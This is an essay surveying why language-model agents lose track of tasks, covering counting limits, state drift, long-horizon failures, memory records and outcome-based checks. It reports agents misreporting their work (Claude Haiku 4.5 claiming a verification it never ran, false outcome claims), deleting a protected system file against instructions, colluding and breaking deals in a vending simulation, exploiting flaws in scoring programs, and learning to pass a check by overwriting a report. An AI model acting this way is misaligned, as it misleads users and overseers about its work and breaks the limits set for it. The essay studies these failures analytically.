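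Every measurement that gave a clear result, from a total of 205 models, showed a limit. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5's was 317. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to the limit and then collapsed within a narrow range. Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, and others were off by exactly 100. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers, 32 were exactly 100 too low.

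The choice of symbols also affected how far a model could count. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Still, across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity, and differences in how the sequence was written for only 6%.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found that the median change in counting limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Their explanation is that the items all look the same, so a model can write "37 so far" but can't tie that note to the place where it stopped. On tasks whose intermediate results can be named and found again, the three reasoning models they tested handled loads up to several times their counting limits.

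In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan argued that models only imitate rule-following and that the illusion ends when they run out of internal states. This goes too far, because an eight-digit pocket calculator also has a limit, and we don't say that it only imitates addition below that limit. The effect of the separator is better evidence for their view, since a calculator doesn't lose digits when someone changes the labels on its keys. The revised paper drops the claim and leaves open whether counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. Dai and Fan also switched off the models' tools in the first version, but an agent that can run code can count the letters with a single command.

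### People on the same questions

People also make mistakes that depend on irrelevant details, so the tests need a human comparison. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one scenario, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of him. Other versions replace Chicago with a painting. Turning around doesn't change the answer in either case.

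People chose the right answer 71% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, while Gemma 4 12B, whose pattern of answers was closest to that of people, scored 61%. People and models tended to do worse on the same kinds of question. On compass directions, for example, people were right 64% of the time about distant things such as cities and 58% of the time about nearby ones such as paintings. Gemma also did better with the distant ones.

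Inattention doesn't explain all the human errors. In a second group, Studdiford and Lupyan repeated the questions that people had got wrong, and people tended to make the same mistakes again and even justify them.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, though. In one scenario, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and 79% of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% correctly said that the stew gets colder. Readers may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, because people don't usually mention a stove for no reason. Assuming that details are mentioned for a reason would help in most conversations, but it can't explain why anyone would think that a painting moves from north to south when Ali turns around.

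Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the source of the resemblance. They studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. They measured how each head affected the answer when they changed the relation, such as "north" to "south", or an irrelevant object, such as "painting" to "mountain". Some heads responded mainly to the relation and others mainly to the object. Switching off the object heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. They found much the same across the 15 models they examined this way.

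Gemma therefore seems to resemble people because it matches patterns, and Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people rely heavily on pattern matching too. The inference is plausible but indirect, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons and nobody has switched off the corresponding parts of a human brain to check. The most accurate models also resembled people less. The comparison does show that sensitivity to irrelevant content isn't enough to conclude that a system doesn't reason, unless we are willing to conclude the same about most people.

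### Missing knowledge or uneven use

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a person can do, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A model that recommends walking to the car wash may not know that the car has to be there, or it may know this but not use it. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, supports the second explanation. Models averaged 40% on its questions with an unstated physical requirement. Wu and colleagues' results also support it, since models could often produce the relevant fact once the misleading task was removed.

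Their evidence is less direct than it seems. In the summary of their results, the cases they went back to were ones where a model had recognised the obstacle and complied anyway. Those models unsurprisingly had the knowledge, but that is little evidence about a model that never mentioned the obstacle. Asking about the obstacle separately also makes it easier to notice.

The experiment in which a model had to state its goal is more convincing. "State the goal first" contains no information about cars, so a model that then answers "drive" must already have had the necessary knowledge. For such questions, the better explanation is that models use their knowledge unevenly. That may not explain every failure. More reasoning didn't change the typical counting limit, which looks like a limit on what these models can do without tools. The stories don't clearly support either explanation, because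 the probes may have detected surprise instead of contradiction.

These failures are easy to accept for anyone who, like Piantadosi and Hill, sees meaning as a matter of degree. A model's concept of a car wash might include the need for a car but connect it too weakly with questions about distance. A sceptic such as Bender can reply that people who understand a question don't need help connecting it with its purpose, but Studdiford and Lupyan's participants needed such help too, at least with compass directions. The failures therefore show that a model's answers may reflect the facts under one wording and not another, but they can't show that its words have no meaning.

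When an agent fails to use something it has learned, the result for the user is no better than if it had never learned it, but the remedy is different. More training text won't help much if the agent has already learned that a car wash needs a car, but a harness that makes it state the goal before it acts might help.

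## Where agents lose track of their environment

An agent in a simulated office had to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open its conversation with Mark Johnson, but its click command was malformed and the page didn't change. The agent went on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike, whose name was still on the screen.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to explain unfaithful actions, which contradict something in the agent's context. The failed click was only a mistake, because the agent didn't know how that kind of page worked. The message was unfaithful, because the agent's latest observation showed which conversation was open. It was also coherent, since a competent agent would have sent the same message after a successful click. But this agent's click had failed, so the message did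 not reflect which conversation was open.

### What an action can contradict

Zhang and colleagues call unfaithful actions hallucinations and sort them by what they contradict:

| The action contradicts | Example |
|---|---|
| The task instructions | The agent acts on a wish the user never expressed |
| The agent's own history | The agent repeats a step it has already completed |
| What the agent has just observed | The agent clicks a button that isn't on the page |

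An agent can also make up a fact instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In one test, an agent asks a colleague for the list of people at a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organised it. Nothing in the agent's context answers this. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was the engineering department, and GPT-4o also answered as if it knew. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user.

Zhang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training on conversations encourages such guesses. A chatbot that fills a gap with something plausible keeps the conversation going, but when an agent does this, other people may act on the invented answer.

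### Replaying a single moment

Unfaithful actions are hard to study because the same agent may take a different path each time it runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran agents in six simulated environments and looked for moments when something had gone wrong but the context contained enough evidence to choose the right action. They saved a snapshot of the agent's full context at each of these moments and asked other models to produce the next action from it. To get more test cases, they used the model o4-mini to rewrite the observations in some snapshots.

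O4-mini also rated each action as faithful, unfaithful or incomplete. An incomplete action could be one where the agent kept searching for a missing field without reporting that it was missing. The table shows how often five of the models acted unfaithfully in mid-2025.

| Model | All snapshots | Page didn't change as expected | Goal was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29% | 21% | 46% |
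| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32% | 46% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 39% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 56% | 65% |

These percentages don't show how often agents act unfaithfully in ordinary use, because the researchers chose moments at which agents tend to go wrong. Small differences between models mean little, because o4-mini agreed with human labels on only 76% of a sample of 160 actions. The tested models are also now more than a year old.

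The method isolates one kind of failure. The researchers kept only snapshots that contained the information the agent needed, so the agent can't have failed for lack of it. It also can't have run out of steps or made an earlier mistake, since it had to choose only one action. The method can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake one step later, though that would have been too late if it had already sent a password to the wrong person.

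### Acting on facts that have changed

During a longer task, an agent may act on an old fact even though a newer one is also in its context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) calls this state drift. Suppose a user says that a report is due on Friday, so a reminder should go out the day before. Later the user moves the deadline to Wednesday. An agent that still sends the reminder on Thursday has not changed the reminder date to match the new deadline, even though that deadline is in its context.

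To separate state drift from other failures, Fan and colleagues first rule out the alternatives. If the current fact is missing from the context, the failure lies in retrieval. If the agent's written reasoning uses the current fact and then makes a mistake, the failure lies in the reasoning. They also exclude answers that are right but badly formatted, and they drop any failure they can't assign. They applied this procedure to several existing tests, using language models as judges:

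| Test | Failures examined | State drift | Failed retrieval | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryArena, shopping | 200 | 63.5% | 22.5% | 9.5% |
| MemoryArena, search | 200 | 38.5% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
| MemoryArena, travel | 200 | 19.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| LongMemEval, all evidence supplied | 36 | 44.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

In the LongMemEval test, every relevant fact was in the prompt, so retrieval could not fail. The percentages are shares of failures, not of all answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 270 of the 306 questions correctly, so the 16 confirmed cases of state drift are about 5% of the questions.

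The labels are also uncertain. A judge from a different model family agreed with the original judge only modestly (a score of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). People who checked the labels found less state drift than the judges did, so Fan and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds. They also say that more reasoning doesn't help, since accuracy on 50 questions fell from 84% to 76% when DeepSeek's reasoning was switched on. With so few questions, that drop could easily be chance, and a modest benefit would have been just as hard to detect.

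Their own benchmark avoids the problem of labels. They generate each conversation from a list of updates, so a program can compute the current answer. Another program computes the answer a particular shortcut would give, such as choosing the most frequent value. If the agent gives the shortcut's answer, the researchers can tell that it used an outdated or irrelevant value rather than making a random mistake. An agent can't pass by always trusting the latest message, because in some conversations the earlier decision still holds.

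When DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.5-9B had the whole conversation in their context, each gave the current answer only 14.9% of the time. Fan and colleagues designed these conversations to catch models that rely on shortcuts, so ordinary conversations should be easier. But the shorter test conversations contain only about 3,000 tokens, far fewer than current models can hold, so many of the failures can't be due to a lack of room.

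### Leaving a path that was working

Agents also go wrong after a good start. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools. The agents couldn't see the full list of tools and had to search for the ones they needed. Every task required at least five different tools, and each might supply a fact, such as an order number, that the next one needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 52%.

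To find where failed attempts went wrong, the researchers counted a tool call as progress if it produced a new fact needed on at least one route to the answer. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's recorded failures and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made progress, then made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again. Liu and colleagues call this "irrecoverable drift". It means that the agent stopped following any route to the answer, whether or not it was using an outdated fact, so it isn't the same as state drift.

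Liu and colleagues found that the agent started making progress again after a wrong turn in only 3.0% of failures across four models, and they conclude that agents rarely recover. This percentage can't show that by itself, because it leaves out every attempt in which the agent took a wrong turn, recovered and solved the task. Finding the recovery rate would require counting wrong turns in successful attempts too.

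In failed attempts, the agents had already found a tool that would have helped before 78% of their unhelpful calls. They preferred tools from their latest searches, even when an older one would have been more useful. Even when a useful tool reappeared in recent search results after an agent had gone wrong, the agent often failed to choose it. So the information was in the context, as in Zhang and colleagues' snapshots, but it didn't determine what the agent did.

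Liu and colleagues also replaced some tools with broken versions. One version returned an error message, and another returned nonsense without warning, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund. These silent failures lowered accuracy more than error messages did for every model compared, and agents more often passed the bad values on to other tools. When the researchers left only the longest route to each answer open, GPT-5.4 solved 11.4% of the tasks.

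### As tasks get longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (April 2026) studied long-task failures in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* by lengthening tasks step by step. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots). They measured a task's length by the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so a task didn't count as longer when an agent kept retrying the same action.

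Success fell slowly at first and then collapsed, early for websites and simulated robots and later for operating systems and databases. In every setting except the robots, the differences between models then shrank because all of them were failing.

Wang and colleagues sort the failures into seven types:

- **Environment.** The agent fails to notice a change or a failed action.
- **Instruction.** The agent misreads an instruction, or the instruction itself is unclear.
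- **False assumption.** The agent takes something for granted without checking it.
- **Planning error.** The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- **Catastrophic forgetting.** The agent ignores an earlier instruction that is still in its context.
- **History error accumulation.** An early mistake carries over into later steps.
- **Memory limitation.** Earlier information has dropped out of the context.

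Two of their examples show why it matters whether the relevant information is still in the agent's context. In one, an agent scrolls through a long list of contributors and loses the earlier entries because they no longer fit in its context. In the other, an agent is told not to modify sensitive system files and later runs a script that deletes one, even though the instruction is still in its context. A larger context would help only the agent with the list.

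The researchers used a language model to label most of the failures, after checking it against human labels on 40 attempts. Planning errors and the two kinds of forgetting made up much of the total. A single failure can belong to several types, though, so we can't identify one main cause from the shares.

### The right events without the right causes

An agent can produce the right result in the wrong way. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) has language models maintain a simulated world. The model reads a story a few events at a time and has to record each change in a database. For example, a courier brings a card to a gate, and a guard uses the card to open it. If the model records that the gate is open but not that the guard received the card, the gate's final state is correct, but the record doesn't show how the guard could have opened it.

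The researchers scored separately whether the required events happened and whether they stood in the right relations, such as cause and effect, order and timing. Qwen 3.8 Max did best, with 0.81 for events and 0.74 for relations. The other models scored 0.69 to 0.75 for events but only 0.51 to 0.63 for relations. Causal relations were the weakest part for all eight models at the hardest level, where a model starts with only a map. Their average pass rate at that level was 36%, compared with 68% when the model received the objects and rules ready-made.

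This is a stricter test of a world model than asking whether the gate is open. It matters for agents because what can happen next often depends on how a situation came about. If the guard never received the card, he can't use it to open the gate again the next day. A language model judged which events had taken place, and programs then checked the relations between those events. Some scores may be wrong because of the model's judgments.

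### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how long agents could keep a simple business going. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. The agent e-mailed suppliers, set prices and told a second agent to stock the machine. No single task was difficult, but a run could last for hundreds of simulated days.

Every model had runs that broke down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and inventory at the end of its five runs, while the only person who tried the same task, for five hours, reached $844. But Sonnet's worst result was $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

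Sonnet's shortest run first went wrong when the agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and told the second agent to stock products that weren't there. It also acted as if ten days without sales would end the business, when the actual rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, e-mailed imaginary executives and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee was still being charged to its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

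Each of these messages makes sense as a reply to the one before it. After an "urgent" appeal gets no answer, a final notice is a likely continuation. The agent could have ended the crisis by checking its stock and waiting for the delivery, but its own earlier messages about a system failure made that a less natural next step.

The agent received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and had to save anything older in notes. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between its breakdowns and the point at which the context window filled up, and they conclude that memory limits were not the cause. This rules out the simple explanation that agents fail as soon as old messages start to disappear. It is weaker evidence against memory problems in general, because losing a delivery date may do no harm until days later.

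Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of more than 1,500 papers, warn against treating a long task, a long context and a long memory as the same thing. The number of steps is a property of the task, the amount of text that can be read at once is a property of the model, and what carries over between sessions depends on the whole system. A model with a huge context window can still start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

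Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson developed the test, has since made it harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, but the best models make only a small fraction of that.

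In August 2026 Andon Labs released results from a variant in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could e-mail one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. The results aren't comparable with those of an agent without competitors. They are also weaker evidence about losing track than the early breakdowns, since an agent can follow its stock perfectly and still make little money by negotiating badly.

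*AutoVend* (2026), an October benchmark covering several vending sites, similarly argues that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It therefore links its scores to individual sites and to what happens there.

### How errors add up

Wang and colleagues explain the collapse on long tasks partly by arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, if the steps are independent, and if a single error ruins the task, the probability of completing n steps is

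P(success) = pⁿ

If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error, and less than a 1% chance of completing 500.

LeCun has long used the same calculation against language models, with tokens as the steps. He assumes that each token has a fixed chance of making the answer wrong, and that no later token can correct the error. A model that errs on one token in 1,000 would then get a 1,000-token answer right only 37% of the time. He concludes that generating text token by token can't be made reliable for long outputs.

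The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the assumption that no error is ever repaired. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and r the share of errors that the agent notices and puts right before they do any harm. The chance of success becomes

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With e at 1%, the results are:

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
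| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. But some errors can't be repaired, such as sending a password to the wrong person. If 10% of errors are like this and the agent repairs 90% of the rest, its success rate over 100 steps falls from 90% to 83%.

### How well agents repair their errors

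Repair depends first on the agent receiving information about what happened. A forecasting test in *World Agent* shows how much this can matter. Models predicted which facts about a simulated world would change and what their new values would be. The score combined the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of actual changes that the model predicted, and 1 was perfect.

When models received only a rough description of the rules and never saw the true state again, their average score fell from 0.27 to 0.04 over the simulation. When they chose actions and saw the actual changes after each one, it fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. The feedback gave them a fresh starting point after each action, so an error at one step didn't have to affect all the later ones. They were still not good at forecasting, and their predictions 48 time units ahead scored about 0.15.

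Agents don't always use such information. Some of Zhang and colleagues' snapshots contained an earlier mistake and feedback that clearly identified it. GPT-4o's next action was still unfaithful in 31% of these cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 19%. Liu and colleagues told agents to keep going whenever they were about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. With some tools sabotaged, this usually raised accuracy by less than five percentage points, since extra time doesn't much help an agent that doesn't know which step went wrong.

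### Errors that depend on one another

LeCun's calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found good evidence against this assumption. In their simulated stock market, an agent has to maximise profit while others send it messages urging it to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini gave in to this pressure, but the newer models they tested kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

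The researchers then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had already gone wrong. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. The chance of an error depended heavily on the errors already in the context.

In another version, the goal changed partway through from cutting emissions to making a profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, most of the newer models invested new money for profit but kept the low-emission stocks already in the portfolio, even though their instructions covered the whole budget. Menon and colleagues ran each stock-market experiment with only ten random variations, and only five in a second setting, a hospital emergency room. The effect was different in the emergency room setting, so its size may not carry over to other tasks.

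Dependence between errors can make the outcome better or worse than the simple formula predicts. Suppose an agent still gets 99% of steps right on average, but its errors come in bursts of five, with the first error causing the other four. A burst then occurs about once every 500 steps, so 82% of 100-step tasks contain no errors. The remaining tasks typically contain several errors, which makes them harder to rescue.

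Error rates can also vary by task. If the agent makes no errors on half its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half, its average accuracy per step is again 99%, and it completes about 57% of the 100-step tasks. Agents with the same average can therefore complete 37%, 57% or 82% of these tasks, so we can't predict how an agent will do on long tasks from the average alone.

Wang and colleagues' results don't fit the simple formula well either. With a constant error rate, success falls fastest at the start. If an agent gets 99% of steps right, its success rate falls by about 10 percentage points over the first 10 steps, but only about 4 between the 90th and the 100th. Wang and colleagues instead found a gentle decline followed by a collapse. This suggests that steps become harder as a task gets longer, though the comparison is rough because their difficulty levels don't all add the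 same number of steps.

### Agents that do finish long tasks

The strongest evidence against a fixed error rate is that agents now complete much longer tasks than they used to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's January 2026 table, *Time Horizon 1.1*, lists 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

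We can convert these horizons into error rates by assuming that a fatal, unrepaired error is equally likely in every minute of human work. A horizon of 3.5 minutes then implies an 18% chance of such an error per minute, and a horizon of 16 hours implies about 0.07%. Under this assumption, the rate fell by a factor of about 250 in three years. LeCun's formula allows for this because it sets no lower limit on the error rate. These models still generate text token by token, so generating text this way doesn't by itself prevent them from completing long tasks.

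The horizon measurements also have limits. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and it described the figures it published in June as not robust. An agent may also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, so the horizon depends on whether the evaluators catch such attempts and count them as failures. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu accept the trend as a measurement but say researchers still dispute whether it carries over to messier work outside the tests. And a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success fails half the tasks of that length, which is a poor record for an agent that handles passwords.

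ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether agents can keep track of their environment. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so an agent has to find out what its actions do. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so the gap reflects the change of harness, not a newer model. How well an agent keeps track of its environment therefore depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself.

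These scores are strong evidence that language-model agents can follow a changing situation over many steps. But the games display the result of each move directly, so even perfect play doesn't establish that an agent would notice if a refund tool returned an irrelevant word like "tuna".

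## Tying agents to the world with tools, feedback and records

Engineers can improve each step by which a fact is observed, enters an agent's context and shapes what the agent writes. Tool calls and checks bring observations into the context, and a record of current facts helps the model use the right ones. Training on outcomes changes the model itself, so it more often takes actions that work.

### Looking up the answer

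Retrieval software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the task and adds them to the context. A tool call can do the same with a live source, such as a calendar. An answer that follows the calendar changes as soon as the calendar does, without the retraining needed to change an answer that comes from the model's parameters alone.

In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built replicas of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and had agents based on nine models carry out 224 tasks by writing code that sent commands to the replicas. Including a service's documentation in the prompt raised the share of tasks completed by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with runs in which the agents had to find out which commands existed by trying them.

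Documentation helped most where the models had the least prior knowledge. Box introduced commands for "hubs", which group files, in July 2025, after most of the models had finished training. Documentation raised the average score, which gives partial credit, by 19 points on tasks with hubs but by only about 3 on other Box tasks. When the prompt contained the documentation for all four services, the average score on Linear tasks was 4 points lower than with none, perhaps because the irrelevant text distracted the models.

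This is good evidence that agents use a source when they have one, but it doesn't test retrieval, because the researchers chose the documents. It also only partly tests tracking, because the documentation never changed. A stricter experiment would be to rename a command in both the service and its documentation and check whether the agent switches to the new name.

### Multiplying "useful" by "possible"

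SayCan, the robot system mentioned earlier, tied a language model to its surroundings in a different way. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge". At each step it chose the skill with the highest value of

P(skill is the right next step | instruction, steps so far) × P(skill succeeds | current state)

The language model supplied the first number, which was the probability of the skill's description as the next line of the plan. A second network estimated the other number from the camera image. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the calculation could look like this:

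| Skill | Right next step | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model's score measures how well a step fits the text, while a second score depends on what is in the room. The language model alone would choose to pick up a sponge that isn't there, but multiplying the two scores favours looking for one first. If somebody put a sponge in front of the robot, only the second score would change.

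The system chose a suitable plan for 84% of 101 instructions, compared with 67% when it used the language model's number alone. The difference was greatest, 64% against 18%, for 11 instructions that tested whether it took account of the current state of the robot and its surroundings. The robot was less successful at carrying out the plans, completing 74% of the instructions in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and 60% in a real one.

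After the robot tried a skill, SayCan added the skill's description to the plan without checking whether the skill had worked. If the sponge slipped from the gripper, the language model would continue a plan in which the robot had already picked it up. The camera estimates might still rule out the next step, but the plan's text would be wrong. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged this problem and pointed to a follow-up by Huang and colleagues, whose system gave the language model reports of success and descriptions of the scene.

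Newer robot models, such as π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, take in camera images along with the instruction and produce the movements themselves, so if a sponge slips, that can directly affect the next movement. The V-JEPA 2 planner also takes in a new camera image after each movement.

### Looking again after acting

After saving a file, an agent can read it back before reporting success. This protects against tools that return "OK" too early, but only if the check examines the result being reported. An operating system may return a copy from memory, which doesn't show whether the disk has stored the file.

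An agent can also claim to have run a check it never ran. In one of Pysklo and colleagues' examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a hub and add eight files to it. Without documentation, it used the wrong commands and received empty responses. It then reported that it had created the hub, added the files and verified the result. With documentation, it used the right commands and listed the hub's contents before finishing.

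In the logs, looking things up also appears to help agents recover from errors. For most of the models, runs scored higher when the agent looked up a correct value and lower when it repeated a failed action unchanged. Pysklo and colleagues warn against treating these differences as causal, because hard tasks can cause both failed attempts and low scores.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) includes a controlled comparison of feedback. When coding agents could submit their work several times and learn which tests had failed, they solved 83% of ordinary bug-fixing tasks, up from 80%. The gain may be small because the agents could already run code before submitting.

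### A record of what is true now

Fan and colleagues built StateMem, a record kept outside the conversation, to reduce state drift, in which an agent acts on an outdated fact even though the current one is in its context. After each message, a language model extracts the facts, notes which other facts they depend on, and marks any earlier fact that the message replaces. An ordinary program then flags everything that depended on the replaced fact. If a report's deadline moves from Friday to Wednesday, StateMem marks the Friday deadline as replaced and flags Thursday's reminder for recalculation. When a question comes, the model receives only the facts that haven't been replaced, with any flags.

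The table compares StateMem with three alternatives on the researchers' own 322-question test. "Drift" is the share of answers that matched what a reader who had failed to follow the changes would say.

| What the model answers from | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: correct | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: drift | Qwen-3.5-9B: correct | Qwen-3.5-9B: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 14.9% | 64.0% | 14.9% | 65.5% |
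| Passages found by keyword | 14.3% | 59.9% | 12.5% | 60.9% |
| Mem0, a memory system | 17.7% | 59.9% | 14.9% | 62.7% |
| StateMem | 36.3% | 49.1% | 23.3% | 64.3% |

Compared with using the whole conversation, StateMem lowered drift by 15 percentage points with DeepSeek but by only one with Qwen. Qwen gave more correct answers mainly because it gave fewer answers that matched none of the plausible options. A low drift rate can also be misleading. Another memory system, LightMem, had a low rate with DeepSeek (14.9%) only because it gave a plausible answer to just 52 of the 322 questions.

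Marking replaced facts was the most useful part of the record. DeepSeek answered 17.4% of questions correctly with a record that only listed facts, and 29.8% when the record also marked which facts had been replaced. Flagging dependent facts helped with the recalculations it was meant for, but it also cast doubt on decisions that still held, and DeepSeek did slightly better overall without it. Fan and colleagues treat StateMem's lead as an upper bound because its design targets the same errors their test was built to provoke. On LongMemEval, an existing test, DeepSeek scored 65.6% with StateMem and 66.6% with the whole conversation.

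A further experiment suggests that the record may not have to be outside the conversation. Before answering, the model wrote out the history of each relevant value and worked out which was current. As a control, it wrote notes of the same length without this structure. With DeepSeek and Mem0, accuracy on 60 scenarios was 28% without either step, 57% with plain notes and 72% with the histories. Across six memory and retrieval systems and both models, the structure added 15 to 32 points. On LongMemEval, however, structuring the notes made little difference with DeepSeek.

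On the same 60 scenarios, Qwen scored at least 57% with the histories and 28% with StateMem. So when a conversation fits in the context, working out the current facts at the time of the question seems to matter more than storing them elsewhere. A separate record is more likely to be useful when the conversation is too long to fit. Both methods track only what people have told the agent, so if someone moves the deadline in a phone call, the record will still give the old date.

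### Comparing the environment before and after

Agent-Diff judges an agent by what it changed. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Software copies every table in the service's database before the agent starts.
2. The agent works on the task.
3. The software copies the tables again and lists every row that the agent added, deleted or altered.
4. A program compares this list with the changes the task required.

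Any change that the task doesn't explain counts as a failure, apart from fields the designers chose to ignore, such as automatic timestamps. The score for a task is

score = clean × (number of required changes made)

where "clean" is 1 if there were no unexplained changes and 0 otherwise. In one task, the agent must find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the one in the wrong folder, and tag the other "Latin_America" if its text mentions Argentina. An agent that tags the right copy but deletes an unrelated file as well scores zero.

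The comparison can't show whether the agent read the file before tagging it, and it doesn't cover what the agent tells the user. To study false claims, Pysklo and colleagues had a language model read the logs and sort the claims into categories:

| Kind of false claim | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Parameter | Presents an invented name, identifier or time as real |
| State | Invents a condition of the environment |
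| Outcome | Reports success although the evidence shows the task is unfinished |
| Action | Reports an action that doesn't appear in the log |
| Capability | Assumes a tool can do something it can't |
| Context | Cites information found in neither the instructions nor the results |

False claims other than invented parameters, which the researchers counted separately, appeared in 37% of runs. The rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 62% for Llama 4 Scout. Supplying documentation lowered the rate by 21 percentage points.

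These rates depend on the judgement of Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the nine models tested. The boundaries between types of failure are also unclear. For example, the researchers used a case in which gpt-oss-120b forgot to delete a calendar and then falsely reported that everything was done to illustrate faulty reasoning. A program could test some claims more directly, such as whether a calendar was deleted, by comparing the agent's final report with the list of changes.

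### Training on outcomes

A check like this can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In a simple version, the agent attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each failed one a weight of −0.25.

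When a program checks the outcome and sets the reward, training adjusts the model's parameters according to what happened, without relying on a rater's opinion. But this only helps with what the program checks. If it looks at the disk and ignores the agent's report, an agent that saves the file and then reports it falsely still gets the full reward.

SayCan offers some evidence that learning from outcomes helps. Its estimates of success came from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, and adding them raised planning success from 67% to 84%. But people judged from videos which attempts had succeeded, and the training did not change the language model.

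The main limit of training on a check is that the agent learns to pass the check, which may differ from doing the task. Suppose an agent has to correct a date in report.txt, and the check only tests whether the file contains the new date. A careful edit passes 70% of the time because the agent sometimes makes a formatting error. Replacing the whole report with the date always passes, so once the agent has tried it, training will favour it.

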